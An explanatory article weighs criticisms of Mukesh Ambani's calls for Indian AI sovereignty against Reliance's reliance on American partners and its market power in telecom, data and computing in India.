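# Criticisms of Mukesh Ambani's AI sovereignty claims and Reliance's market power

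## What Ambani claims and what Reliance is building

Mukesh Ambani is the chairman and managing director of Reliance Industries, an Indian conglomerate with businesses in oil, telecom, retail, media and energy. He argues that Indians must own the data they produce and that India must build its own artificial intelligence (AI) instead of renting it from abroad. He has offered to have Reliance do much of the building. Critics have objected to both the argument and the offer, partly because of Reliance's American partners and partly because of the power it already has in India.

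According to Reliance Industries' *Transcript- RIL AGM* (2026), the official text of its June 2026 shareholder meeting, the group had revenue of about 11.8 trillion rupees ($124 billion) in the year to March 2026. Jio Platforms, its telecom and digital subsidiary, had more than 524 million users by the time of the meeting. Jio's board approved a draft prospectus for a stock market listing the same day. Reliance Intelligence, the AI subsidiary, dates from August 2025.

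Ambani and his company often describe their plans as "sovereign". Sovereign AI is AI that a country can build, run and govern without needing permission from foreign companies or states. How much independence this requires is disputed, and much of the argument about Reliance depends on the answer. Another recurring term, compute, means the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that trains and runs AI models. Builders give the size of a data centre as the electrical power it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), where 1 GW is 1,000 MW.

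### The 2019 campaign over data

In February 2017, five months after Jio began service, Ambani called data "the oxygen of digital life" and said that no Indian should go short of it or find it unaffordable, according to Governance Now's *Data is oxygen of digital life* (2017). By December 2018 he had begun talking about who owns data, and told an audience in Mumbai that "data colonisation is as bad as the previous forms of colonisation". By data colonisation he means foreign companies owning and profiting from Indians' data.

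He made the case more fully on 18 January 2019 at Vibrant Gujarat, an investment summit in Gandhinagar that Prime Minister Narendra Modi had opened. Ambani said that Gandhi had led a movement against political colonisation and that Indians now had to start one against data colonisation. Firstpost's *Vibrant Gujarat Summit 2019* (2019) quoted him as saying that India's data should be controlled and owned by Indian people "and not by corporates, especially global corporations". Firstpost disclosed under the article that it belongs to a media group Reliance controls, but The Week (2019) carried nearly identical words.

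Taken literally, that sentence means individuals should own their data and no company should, whether Reliance, Google or Facebook. NDTV (2019) also quoted Ambani making a narrower claim, that Indians alone should own and control the data, "not the global corporates", which would leave Indian companies free to go on collecting it. Ambani said that bringing control home would return "Indian wealth back to every Indian", but Firstpost's account of the speech describes no way for a Jio customer to own, sell or withdraw the data that Jio holds about her.

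Ambani told Modi he was sure the prime minister would make the return of data "one of the principal goals of your Digital India mission", the government's programme for putting services and citizens online. Officials were already working on a more specific measure, data localisation, which requires companies to store data about a country's people inside that country. India's central bank had ordered payment companies to do this in April 2018. The government was considering a draft law that would extend the requirement to all companies, and an e-commerce policy with a similar rule for customer data.

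Localisation only partly achieves what Ambani said he wanted, because a foreign company that moves its servers to Mumbai has complied but still decides what to do with the data. It also raises foreign companies' costs of competing in India, and Reliance had an interest in that. In the same speech Ambani announced that Jio and Reliance Retail, which then had over 9,000 stores, would launch an online shopping platform for small shopkeepers, which would compete with Amazon and Walmart. A month earlier the government had barred foreign-owned online retailers from pushing merchants into exclusive deals and from selling the goods of companies they held equity in. A storage rule would have added to these rivals' burden, while Reliance, with its customers and operations in India, presumably had much less to move.

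In *Raja Mandala*, a newspaper column published four days after the speech, the foreign-policy analyst C. Raja Mohan (2019) saw Ambani's campaign as "very much part of the efforts by private capital world-wide" to write the rules of the digital age. He compared Ambani with three other executives. Jack Ma of Alibaba wanted e-commerce to flow more freely across borders, and his company stood to handle that trade. Tim Cook of Apple was campaigning for a strict American privacy law, which would hurt Google and Facebook far more than Apple, which depends less on personal data. Brad Smith of Microsoft was organising technology companies behind a cybersecurity accord. Although Ambani used nationalist language and Ma used universal language, the rules each executive sought would have a large effect on his own business.

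Mohan concluded that the government had to weigh competing interests, including those of domestic and foreign capital, and could not treat any one company's programme as the national interest. He did not call Ambani insincere or localisation a bad policy. His conclusion has held up. In Reliance's May 2026 annual report, Ambani (2026) wrote that "What is good for India is good for Reliance". Most of his critics worry about the converse claim, that what is good for Reliance is good for India.

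### From who owns the data to what computing costs

In June 2025, six years after the Gujarat speech, Ambani still did not present large-scale computing as Reliance's business. In an interview with the consultancy McKinsey, quoted by TelecomTalk, he said that to use AI to solve India's problems "we need not go into the high-risk GPU game", and that Reliance should work "downstream". GPUs are the chips that do most AI computation. He may have meant designing chips, which Reliance still does not propose to do, rather than buying them, but TelecomTalk understood him to be avoiding capital-heavy areas in general. Reliance had already announced a partnership with the chip company Nvidia on AI infrastructure in October 2024.

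Whatever he meant in June, data centres came first when he launched Reliance Intelligence at the shareholder meeting of 29 August 2025. He gave the company four missions, which Reliance Industries' *Reliance at the Forefront of Building a Deep-tech Economy for Viksit Bharat* (2025) sets out:

- to build gigawatt-scale data centres at Jamnagar, in Gujarat, running on Reliance's own green energy
- to house partnerships with foreign technology companies and open-source communities
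- to provide AI services for consumers, businesses, and sectors such as education, health care and agriculture
- to gather researchers, engineers and designers

At the same meeting he announced a closer partnership with Google and a joint venture with Meta. He said the venture would "enable sovereign hosting and governance within India". "Sovereign" here describes where a model runs and under whose rules, not who made it.

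Ambani gave the best-known statement of his position on 19 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. FinTech BizNews' *AI Is Akshaya Patra, RIL To Invest Rs10 Tn* (2026) printed the full speech. Ambani described a world in which compute is concentrated, data is controlled and capability sits behind barriers of capital and geography in the Global North. He then said that "India cannot afford to rent intelligence", a line that also appears in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Mukesh Dhirubhai Ambani* (2026), a transcript of the session.

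Ambani's next sentence is less famous but more informative about the plan. Having warned that India "cannot afford" to rent intelligence, he promised that Jio would therefore cut the cost of intelligence as dramatically as it cut the cost of data. He promised a lower price rather than ownership. That promise fits the warning if "cannot afford" is meant literally, and AI from abroad is too expensive for a country of India's income. It fits less well if the worry is that a foreign supplier could one day withdraw the service, because cheap access can be withdrawn too.

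Ambani then pledged that Jio and Reliance would invest ten lakh crore rupees, or ten trillion, over seven years. Entrepreneur India's *India Cannot Afford to Rent Intelligence* (2026) put this at $109.8 billion, for AI and data infrastructure. The summit as a whole produced some $250 billion of AI infrastructure deals that week. In the speech, Ambani did not break down the sum or say how much of it would be new money. He said scarce and costly compute was the biggest constraint in AI, so Reliance would create "sovereign compute infrastructure" with three parts: the Jamnagar data centres, with over 120 MW due in the second half of 2026; up to 10 GW of surplus green power; and smaller computing sites spread through Jio's network, close to users.

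Data now played a smaller part in Ambani's argument. He listed "data residency", a promise about where data is kept, among the guarantees that Jio would offer, but he no longer demanded that every Indian should own her data. He also played down the race to build the best model, saying that what counted now was who could build the strongest ecosystem for using AI quickly and at scale. Reliance would still "aspire" to breakthroughs in foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. He said foreign companies would join as "co-architects" and India would not be an importer of intelligence.

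The change is understandable, because large AI models made chips and electricity the scarce inputs. In 2019 the companies that profited from Indians' data mainly sold advertising and goods, so the dispute was naturally about data. But Ambani was then asking the government for a policy, and by 2026 the remedy he announced was a private investment by Reliance, on which its shareholders expect a return. Reliance's stake in localisation has also grown, since a company that sells computing in India gains customers from any rule that keeps data in the country.

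Ambani again called for AI sovereignty at the shareholder meeting of 19 June 2026. He said that energy self-sufficiency and AI self-sufficiency "must become our national missions", and that India "should not be a mere consumer of AI created elsewhere" but had to become a creator of AI and a global leader in it. He was also open about the commercial aim of building "a profitable AI infrastructure, platform, and services business".

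The details came from his son Akash Ambani, the managing director of Jio Platforms, and Outlook Business also attributes them to him. Akash spoke of "India's sovereign AI backbone" at Jamnagar and said that Reliance would commission the first 120 MW by the end of 2026. Reliance was also bringing into operation a first batch of Nvidia's GB300 chips. He said these were equivalent to more than 75,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips in their speed at running models, as opposed to training them, and that capacity could grow to the equivalent of over 200,000 once the 120 MW is fully in use. He also said that no company could build the future alone, so the right course was to combine foreign technology with Indian infrastructure and "India-first governance". That is a much easier standard to meet than self-sufficiency, which his father set within the same hour.

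### The case for Reliance

The best evidence that Ambani can keep his promise to make a costly digital service cheap for hundreds of millions of people is that he has done something similar with Jio. When Jio started in 2016, mobile data in India was expensive and slow. Jio made voice calls free and sold data cheaply, and in October 2024 Ambani said its data cost 15 US cents a gigabyte. By Reliance Industries' own figures, Jio's network carried 241 exabytes (241 billion gigabytes) in the year to March 2026, and its average customer now uses 42.3 gigabytes a month. Mohan, who was not a committed supporter of the data campaign, wrote in 2019 that Ambani had disrupted the telecom market in about two years.

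It is less certain how far this record applies to AI. Once an operator has built a network with spare capacity, carrying another gigabyte costs it very little, and a company with enough money can fill the network by cutting prices. But every answer from an AI model uses chip time and electricity, and Reliance buys its chips from a supplier whose prices it does not set. The cost of AI in India may well still fall steeply, but some of that fall would be due to chip designers and model builders elsewhere.

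The argument from scarcity does not depend on the comparison with Jio. An Indian start-up or hospital that wants to run a large model needs chips, and if India has too few, it must pay for capacity abroad or do without. More data centres in India would ease the shortage regardless of who owned them or designed the chips. A critic can therefore reject the word "sovereign" and still agree that India needs more computing capacity.

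Few Indian companies could pay for what Reliance pledged in February. Its capital spending over the five years to March 2026 came to 648,428 crore rupees ($68.4 billion). Reliance estimates that this was almost a third of all the capital India's fifty largest companies invested in that time. S&P and Moody's both rate its credit two notches above the Indian government's. The pledge works out at roughly 143,000 crore a year, close to the 144,271 crore of capital spending by the whole group, including its refineries and shops, in the latest year.

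Reliance's other advantage is energy. The first 120 MW at Jamnagar would use just over one per cent of the 10 GW of green power that Ambani says the company can spare. Most of that power is solar, so a data centre can use it at night only if it is stored. Reliance is building a battery factory at Jamnagar and solar plants in nearby Kutch, so it at least has a plan for storage and would not have to wait for someone else to supply the power.

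Critics of this case say that an AI business that relies on Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia still rents its intelligence, wherever its data centres are. They also worry that Reliance, whose size makes it a credible builder, could come to control too much of India's telecom, data and computing, leaving Indians dependent on one domestic group instead of foreign companies. The 120 MW is a small part of the gigawatts in Ambani's speeches, and critics doubt that the rest will follow on the schedule or at the scale he has promised. Some of these critics name Ambani or Reliance. Others write about Indian AI policy in general, and their arguments apply to him only where his plans share the features they object to.

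## Whether the American partnerships contradict the sovereignty claim

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia do different things for Reliance, and losing some of them could hurt it far more than losing others. Critics tend to list these American partners together, as though each proved the same point.

### What each partner does

Google and Meta both own shares in Jio. Meta, then called Facebook, invested $5.7 billion in April 2020 and Google invested $4.5 billion that July, according to the Asia Tech Review newsletter's *Reliance Jio heads for record India IPO*. Jio Platforms' draft prospectus, issued in June 2026, lists Reliance with 66.43 per cent of the shares, a Meta affiliate with 9.98 per cent and Google with 7.73 per cent. The next eight holders were American investment firms and Gulf state funds, including Saudi Arabia's with 2.31 per cent. Together with Meta and Google, they owned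 almost 32 per cent.

Meta's and Google's stakes in Jio give them less power than their size suggests. Ambani chairs Jio's board and three of his children sit on it, while neither Meta nor Google has a nominee there. Asia Tech Review reported that both companies would lose the right to nominate directors once Jio listed. Under Indian company law, Reliance can pass ordinary resolutions alone. Special resolutions, such as those to change the company's articles, need 75 per cent of the votes cast, but Meta and Google hold too little to block them by themselves if most other shareholders vote.

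Google matters more as a supplier. In August 2025 it and Reliance announced a cloud region at Jamnagar, a site from which Google will sell computing. Under the plan described in Arihant Capital's *Reliance, Google Cloud to build AI-focused cloud region in Jamnagar* (2025), Reliance designs and powers the facility, Jio connects it by fibre to Mumbai and Delhi, and Google installs the computing systems, AI models and developers' tools. The intended customers include start-ups, public bodies and Reliance's own shops. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, confirmed that Google Cloud would be Reliance's largest public cloud partner and run its "mission-critical workloads", according to Business Today's *Google & Reliance Join Forces On AI, Cloud & Clean Energy* (2025). Reliance therefore rents Google's computing for its own business and also helps to sell it.

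The two companies expanded their partnership that October, as Reliance Industries announced in *Reliance and Google Partner to Accelerate India’s AI Revolution* (2025). Eligible Jio users would get 18 months of Google's AI Pro plan, which includes its Gemini models, for free. Reliance valued each subscription at 35,100 rupees. Reliance Intelligence would help sell Gemini Enterprise, a platform on which businesses build and run AI agents, and would offer its own agents there. Indian organisations would also get more access to Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Reliance described this access as in line with its vision of "sovereign compute capabilities", although the chips are Google's and customers reach them through Google Cloud.

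Reliance has more control over its joint venture with Meta. Reliance holds 70 per cent and Meta 30 per cent, according to Reliance Industries' *Reliance and Meta Partner for Enterprise AI Solutions for India* (2025). The initial investment of about 855 crore rupees ($100 million) is less than a thousandth of the sum Ambani pledged for AI and data infrastructure six months later. The venture adapts Meta's Llama models for Indian businesses. Llama is an open-weight model, so a company can download its trained parameters and run them on its own machines. The partners said the venture could work in the cloud, on a customer's premises or on its own infrastructure.

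Meta will also lease capacity from Reliance at a 168 MW data centre in Jamnagar, announced in June 2026. Reliance will build the centre within two years and then operate it, supplying the power and network connections. According to the joint statement quoted in The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026), the centre "will serve Meta's global infrastructure". It is larger than the 120 MW that Reliance plans to open first for its "sovereign AI backbone". The lease brings Reliance income and makes Meta depend on an Indian operator, which may help in a dispute. But it does little for Indian start-ups or hospitals that cannot find enough chips, because Meta will be using the capacity.

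Microsoft's role is the hardest to establish. In August 2019, seven months after Ambani's speech against data colonisation, Jio and Microsoft announced a ten-year alliance in which Jio would build data centres and Microsoft would run its Azure cloud service in them. The alliance formally lasts until 2029, but it is unclear how much of it still operates. Microsoft is not among Jio's ten largest outside shareholders, and by 2025 Google was the main cloud partner. Critics who give Microsoft and Google equal weight are probably relying on an old announcement.

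Nvidia supplies the chips for Reliance's own computing, including the GB300s that Akash Ambani described in June 2026. The two companies have worked together since 2023, when they promised to build an Indian language model.

### Who controls each layer

Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of the Bengaluru start-up Sarvam AI, told Business Today that a country has to build sovereignty across every layer of AI: energy, chips, the efficient running of imported systems, models, platforms and applications. He was speaking about India, not Reliance, and he has a commercial interest because Sarvam sells Indian models. Still, his list is a more useful test than counting foreign partners, because it can show where Reliance is independent and where it isn't.

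| Layer | Who controls it at Reliance |
|---|---|
| Energy | Reliance, with its own solar plants and a battery factory under construction |
| Chips | Nvidia and Google design them; Reliance can own chips but cannot make replacements |
| Running the systems | Reliance for its own Nvidia chips; Google for the computing in its cloud region |
| Models | Google for Gemini; Meta trains Llama, but the joint venture can keep and adapt copies |
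| Platforms | Google for Gemini Enterprise; the joint venture, with its Reliance majority, for its own platform |
| Applications | Mostly Reliance, though some of its products run on partners' platforms |

Singling out Reliance over chips would be unfair, because no Indian company could pass this part of the test. Raghavan himself said that India is "not in that race today" and will have to import chips, perhaps for another five years. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, pointed out that all 38,000 chips in the Indian government's own AI computing programme came from American firms.

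The criticism is stronger about models. Sarvam has trained its own, the larger of which has 105 billion parameters, while the AI products that Reliance has announced with its partners use models from Google and Meta. Sarvam was trying to raise about $300 million in mid-2026, according to a Bloomberg report in ThePrint, *Modi’s high-stakes push for sovereign AI faces reality check* (2026). Reliance spends many times that every month, so it has chosen to depend on foreign companies for models when a much poorer Indian company trains its own.

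Ambani responds that using AI widely now matters more than building the best model. The same Bloomberg report put the cost of a single training run for the most advanced systems at $100 million to $1 billion, and Indian models were still far behind the leaders. Buying in better models may well be sensible for Reliance, but it is at least partly renting intelligence, which Ambani had said India could not afford to do.

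### What a cut-off would stop

Indian officials have already seen a foreign supplier withdraw its services. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, a large private oil refiner with Russian backing, from its cloud services, email and office software, citing European Union sanctions. Nayara could not reach its own data, and the standoff lasted about a week. Abhishek Singh, the first head of the government's AI programme, told Bloomberg in a report carried by ThePrint that "Nayara was a reality check". The episode had reminded officials that a company can own data without controlling it.

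Unlike Nayara, Reliance has no Russian parent, and its partners have billions of dollars invested in Jio. But Reliance also runs refineries, and the Nayara case shows that a dispute over oil can disrupt a company's computer systems.

If Google, Meta and Nvidia all had to stop dealing with Reliance tomorrow, Jio users would immediately lose Gemini, which runs on Google's systems, because Google can close an account wherever the customer lives. Businesses would lose Gemini Enterprise and the agents Reliance had built there, and anyone renting TPUs through Google Cloud would lose them too. Reliance would still have the building and electricity at the Jamnagar cloud region, but it probably could not run Google's software there without Google's cooperation. It would also have to move the "mission-critical workloads" it keeps on Google Cloud quickly, so the damage would extend to its older businesses.

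Export controls on new shipments would not switch off the Nvidia chips that Reliance had already installed, and the joint venture could still run its downloaded copies of Llama on them. Under sanctions, however, lawyers might tell the venture to stop using the software even though it still worked.

Reliance's remaining systems would then deteriorate, because it could not replace failed chips or get Nvidia's support for the software that runs them. It also could not get the chips to fill the gigawatts of data centres it has promised. A copy of Llama that no longer received updates would handle a hospital's paperwork as well as before, but rival models elsewhere would soon be much better.

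The venture's position could also weaken without a cut-off, because Meta decides whether to publish the weights of its future models, and the terms announced in 2025 include no promise that it will. If Meta kept its best models closed, the venture could switch to another company's open weights. Sarvam built its first major model on an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and Nvidia also publishes open-weight models. Switching would take work, but this is the part of Reliance's AI business where a foreign partner has the least leverage.

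A restriction by the US government would be harder for Reliance to work around than a dispute with one supplier. In June 2026, Business Today reported that Washington had moved to restrict foreign nationals' access to certain advanced AI models on national security grounds. But the report attributes the move to the government in one passage and to a US court in another. It does not name the models, give the legal basis, or establish how long the restriction lasted or whether it covered any service that Reliance uses.

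The evidence on chips is better. Kazakhstan had to wait for its first supercomputer because of American export controls on Nvidia's products, according to Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. In 2023 the United States put the United Arab Emirates under export restrictions because of its ties to Chinese technology firms. The Emirates reduced those ties in response and, as Joshi recounts, came to rely more on Washington.

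None of this makes a cut-off of Reliance likely. At the $138 billion valuation that Asia Tech Review estimated for Jio's listing, Meta's and Google's shares would be worth about $24 billion, and neither company planned to sell. That gives them a good reason to keep Jio's services running, though they would still have to obey an order from the US government.

### What Indian hosting and ownership secure

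Reliance's main reply to the charge of dependence comes from Akash Ambani, who argues that no company can build the future alone and that foreign technology can be combined with Indian control. To support this, Reliance can point to its two-thirds stake in Jio, its 70 per cent stake in the Meta venture and the data centres at Jamnagar.

Many researchers would accept the premise. Joshi concluded that even the most capable middle powers cannot achieve full AI sovereignty, and recommended "managed interdependence", in which a country builds its own capacity in some areas and spreads its risks in others. Her main example is a supercomputer that the Emirati company G42 will set up in India with Emirati money and American chips, under Indian data rules. Joshi does not discuss Reliance, but its plan looks fairly good by this standard, since an Indian company is putting up most of the money. The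 Emirates have also gained some leverage over Washington by hosting American supercomputers, and Reliance might gain a little by hosting Meta.

Meinhardt and colleagues were more sceptical of the "sovereign" products sold by Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. They found real benefits, including local data storage and first-time access to chips for some developers, but also found that these products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence" on the sellers. For example, a country that builds on Nvidia's systems would have to rewrite a lot of code to move to a rival's chips, and the most viable rivals are usually American too. Reliance has a similar problem. Having several partners protects it if one of them raises prices or loses interest, but all of them are subject to the same government.

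The Stanford brief also helps to show what hosting in India does and does not achieve. It divides sovereign cloud services into three types:

- The American company runs the service itself but adds technical controls, such as encryption keys that the customer holds.
- A local company operates the service using American technology and controls who has administrative access. S3NS in France, which the defence group Thales majority-owns, works this way with Google's cloud.
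- The service runs on separate machines with no connection to the American company's global network, mostly for defence and other sensitive work.

The first type leaves the operator subject to American law, including the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data that American companies store abroad. The second is meant to use a local company to obstruct such demands. The third offers the best protection against a remote shutdown, although the Stanford researchers reported doubts about how separate some of these systems are.

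The Jamnagar cloud region seems closest to the first type, because Google supplies the computing and runs it to its own global standards. Reliance has publicly described the building, the power and the fibre, but not who will hold the encryption keys or the administrators' passwords, which matters more to sovereignty than where the servers are. Storing data in Gujarat makes it easier for Indian courts and police to reach, but does not put it out of reach of American courts and police if an American company can read it.

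Majority ownership has similar limits. With 70 per cent of the joint venture, Reliance can presumably decide most questions about prices, customers and where the models run, but not what Meta puts into the next version of Llama. In an opinion article in The Wire about Google's planned AI hub in Visakhapatnam, the public policy scholar Sushant Kumar wrote that "Hosting is not the same as owning". Reliance will do more than host, because it will own data centres and chips, but owning them does not give it control of its partners' models and software.

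The partnerships contradict Mukesh Ambani's call for AI self-sufficiency, but they could still be compatible with his son's "India-first governance". To show that it meets even that standard, Reliance would have to publish more about who can shut down, inspect or alter the systems at Jamnagar.

### What the partners can learn about Indians

Ambani's campaign began with data, but Reliance has disclosed very little about what its American partners may do with it. Its announcements of the Google and Meta deals give prices, percentages and product names, but do not specify what data either partner may collect from Indian users, how long it may keep the data or whether it may train models on it. The summary of Jio's draft prospectus lists data and privacy breaches among the company's ten main risks, but does not specify what data Jio's two largest outside shareholders may see.

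Meta and Google can obtain Jio customers' data more directly through their products than through their shares in Jio, which do not in themselves entitle them to customers' records. A Jio customer who accepts the free Gemini offer types questions into Google's app and can store up to two terabytes of files with Google. Reliance directs customers to the offer through its MyJio app. It is therefore encouraging them to give their data to Google, although in 2019 Ambani wanted to keep Indians' data out of the hands of global corporations.

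The most developed academic criticism, Mishra's *Data as a national asset*, appeared in the journal *Technology and Regulation* in 2024, before the Gemini deal. Mishra noted the irony that Reliance had become a symbol of India's fight against data colonisation while Meta owned a tenth of Jio. Meta had also linked JioMart, Reliance's shopping service, to WhatsApp. Drawing on reporting in the magazine The Caravan, Mishra argued that this gave Meta an opportunity to gather valuable data on what people need, what they buy and how they manage their money, though the argument does not establish what Meta actually collected.

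Mishra mainly criticized the Indian government, which treats data as a national resource, like coal, that Indian companies should be first to exploit. In his account, the government objects to the extraction of Indians' data only when American companies do it. If he is right, Reliance could buy out Meta and Google and replace every foreign model without giving its customers any more say over their data.

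## Whether Reliance controls too much telecom, data and compute

Reliance's power over customers and competitors in India would remain even if every model it used were Indian. Critics worry that its businesses could reinforce one another. Jio's network gives Reliance hundreds of millions of customers and data on how they use their phones. By bundling AI products with its other services, whether for sale or for free, Reliance can turn those customers into AI users without having to win over each one separately. It can then serve them from its own data centres on its own electricity, while a rival pays the full market price for computing and power. If the new users bring in money and data, Reliance can afford to make a more generous offer later.

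This argument extends to AI a complaint that Bharti Airtel, Jio's largest rival, made about free phone service in 2017. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the argument as a whole, but Reliance describes its position to investors in similar terms. In its draft prospectus, Jio Platforms calls itself a "comprehensive digital gateway" through which many Indians reach the internet and AI. Its customer app, MyJio, averaged 215.9 million monthly users in the year to March 2026, according to *Jio IPO*, Gaurav's summary of the prospectus. The company sees chances to earn money from these users through subscriptions, advertising and cross-selling, and it distributes other companies' services as well as its own.

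### Jio's share of the telecom market

Jio is India's largest telecom operator, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. Most figures below come from the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI), and some percentages are calculated from its totals.

| Measure | Jio | Airtel |
|---|---|---|
| All mobile connections, October 2026 | 39.3% | 38.1% |
| Mobile connections without machines, October 2026 | about 42% | about 35% |
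| Broadband connections, fixed and mobile, October 2026 | 48.9% | 35.1% |
| Home broadband over 5G, October 2026 | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| Operators' adjusted revenue, January to March 2026 | about 45% | about 40% |
| Data traffic, year to March 2026 (Jio's own figure) | about 60% | not given |

The subscriber figures come from the regulator, as reported in Baburajan's *Airtel Beats Jio in Mobile Subscriber Additions in October 2026* (2026). The revenue shares are calculated from amounts reported by Outlook Business. The traffic figure comes from Jio Platforms' *Jio Factsheet 2026* (2026), which does not explain how the company arrived at it.

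The two companies look almost equal in the first row because it includes SIM cards in machines such as electricity meters and vehicles, and Airtel has 61 per cent of those. Machines don't use AI assistants, so the second row is a better guide to how many people each company can reach with an AI offer.

Connections for machines also account for much of Airtel's recent growth. Airtel added about ten million mobile connections between June and October 2026, roughly as many as Jio, and at least 6.5 million of Airtel's were for machines, judging by the October data and the July figures in TRAI's *Highlights of Telecom Subscription Data at the end of July 2026* (2026). Airtel is catching up a little in revenue, however. Its group's adjusted revenue from phone and internet access grew by 3.6 per cent in April to June 2026, against 2.3 per cent for Jio (Baburajan, *Airtel Narrows Reliance Jio’s Lead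 by 1.82 Million Subscribers*, 2026).

Customers can also switch operators. In July 2026 almost 16 million people asked to move their number, equivalent to about 1.4 per cent of all SIM cards held by consumers. But they have few operators to choose from. Jio and Airtel together have 77 per cent of mobile connections, and Vodafone Idea, the third private operator, has 15 per cent.

### What Jio can see, and what it may do with it

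Jio carries 60 per cent of India's data traffic, but most apps and websites encrypt what passes between the phone and their servers, so Jio cannot read it. If a Jio customer asks Gemini about a rash, Jio can see when her phone contacted Google and how much data moved, but not the question or the answer, both of which Google can see.

Jio has the identity details each mobile customer gave when buying a SIM card, along with their approximate location, the numbers they call, what they pay and usually the names of the websites their phone looks up. These records would help a company decide whom to offer a loan or an AI subscription, but they are poor material for training a language model, which needs text, speech and images. Reliance is more likely to get those from its own shopping, streaming and customer support services, or from its own AI assistant if customers adopt one.

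India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires most companies to get consent for a specific purpose and to collect only the data needed for that purpose. On a natural reading, Jio would have to ask customers again before training an AI model on records it keeps to run its phone service. Telecom licences also require operators to keep communications confidential, except when the government orders interception.

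These protections have gaps. The government's November 2025 rules gave companies 18 months to comply, so the main duties are due to begin only in May 2027. The Act covers data about identifiable people, so Jio can still study anonymous patterns, such as which districts use the most video. Consent also may not restrain a company much when customers click through a long notice to get their phones working.

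The Act also does little for competition. A Jio customer can take her number to Airtel, but the Act gives her no right to have her data transferred there in a usable form. It protects her privacy to some degree, but if Jio's records give the company an advantage in selling AI, the Act does not remove that advantage.

### How much of India's computing Reliance has

Reliance is a much smaller force in data centres than in telecom. Property consultants estimate that India had roughly 1.5 GW of total capacity in late 2025. If Reliance opened its first 120 MW at Jamnagar and nobody else built anything, that capacity would make up about 7 per cent of the new total. The 168 MW centre for Meta would raise the share to about 16 per cent. Other companies are building too, so the real shares should be lower.

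These percentages probably understate Reliance's weight in AI, because most existing data centres do ordinary work such as storing files and running websites. Akash Ambani equated the first chips at Jamnagar to more than 75,000 H100s, while the government's whole AI programme has 38,000 chips. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because his is based on speed and the government's is a count of several kinds of chip. Even so, Reliance could become one of the largest suppliers of AI computing in India with its first site.

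Reliance will have rivals. Adani, another conglomerate with its own solar power, said in February 2026 that it would invest $100 billion in AI data centres by 2035, almost as much as Reliance has pledged. Google is building its Visakhapatnam hub with Adani and Airtel, so even Reliance's main cloud partner does not rely on it alone. Yotta, a data centre company in the Hiranandani property group, already rents Nvidia chips to Indian developers. Future market shares calculated from promised gigawatts would be misleading, because nobody knows how much capacity each company will build.

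Critics may also overrate the advantage of owning the energy. A leading AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, while the electricity to run and cool it for a year costs perhaps a thousand. Even free power would not let Reliance undercut a rival by much, and its power isn't free, since it could sell the same electricity to someone else. Its ability to connect a large site quickly may matter more, and so may its capacity to bear losses for years, which its telecom rivals have already had to compete against.

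### The price war of 2016 and the 2017 ruling

When Jio began service in September 2016, more than ten operators were competing for India's mobile customers. Jio gave data away for months before charging low prices, and included television, films, music and cloud storage at little or no cost. The Economist's *Can Mukesh Ambani pull off his biggest gamble yet?* (2026) describes this as Ambani's usual way of entering a market: build first-rate infrastructure, subsidise customers and "sit on losses while rivals bleed". The broker Bernstein estimated that mobile data prices fell by 95 per cent between 2016 and 2019. By then Jio had more than 370 million subscribers and the industry had shrunk to three main providers.

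Bharti Airtel complained to the Competition Commission of India (CCI) that Jio's free offers were predatory pricing, which means selling below cost to weaken or remove competitors. The CCI rejected the complaint in June 2017. It reasoned that Jio was a new entrant without a dominant position and was not preventing others from offering similar services, as PYMNTS's *India* (2017) reported. The CCI said in its order that free services raised no competition concern by themselves "unless the same is offered by a dominant enterprise" with the aim of excluding competitors.

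This was a defensible reading of the law, under which only a dominant company can commit predatory pricing. It also meant the CCI did not have to decide whether Jio was selling below cost, or how the offers would affect competition if they succeeded. A company with enough money could therefore use free service to become dominant, and the rule would apply only afterwards.

It is less clear whether consumers lost out. The usual fear about predatory pricing is that the survivor raises prices once its rivals have gone. Jio's average monthly revenue per user rose 18 per cent, from 181.7 rupees in early 2024 to 214 rupees in early 2026. But customers were also using much more data, and the industry's average revenue per gigabyte was still falling, to 7.13 rupees in April to June 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Internet Subscriber Base Surges To 1.114 Billion In June 2026*. Reliance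 as a whole has not so far made a monopolist's profits. It has earned less than 8 per cent a year on its capital over the past decade, which The Economist put well below its cost of capital.

Jio could not use the 2017 defence again because it is no longer a new entrant, but that alone does not make it dominant. Indian law defines dominance as a position strong enough to let a company act independently of competitors or affect them in its favour, and it sets no fixed market share. The CCI can also consider a company's resources, its links with related businesses and how hard it is for newcomers to enter. These factors all count against Jio, but Airtel is a profitable national rival of nearly the same size. A complainant would need evidence beyond market shares to show that Jio could raise prices or worsen its service without losing many customers to Airtel.

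### The free Gemini offer

Jio's free offer of Google's AI Pro plan resembles its own launch in 2016, except that the free product belongs to another company. Google began with Jio customers aged 18 to 25 and promised to extend the offer to every eligible user (Woodward and Ben-Yair, *Partnering with Reliance to bring the best of Google AI*, 2025). Customers need an unlimited 5G plan costing at least 349 rupees and must keep such a plan for the offer's full 18 months (Business Today, *Reliance, Google partner to offer free Gemini Pro AI access*, 2025). This gives them a reason to stay with Jio and probably persuades some to buy a more expensive plan.

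Reliance values its gift of 18 months of AI Pro at 35,100 rupees. That comes to 1,950 rupees a month, the Indian list price that Republic World (2025) reported, and is about nine times the 214 rupees that Jio earns from an average customer each month. Over the same 18 months, that customer would bring in 3,852 rupees.

The list price is a poor measure of what it costs to give the plan away. If all of Jio's more than 268 million 5G customers claimed the plan, its total list price would be about 9.4 trillion rupees, more than six times Jio's annual revenue and nearly as much as Ambani's seven-year investment pledge. Google is plainly not giving up that much income, because few of these customers would have paid 1,950 rupees a month.

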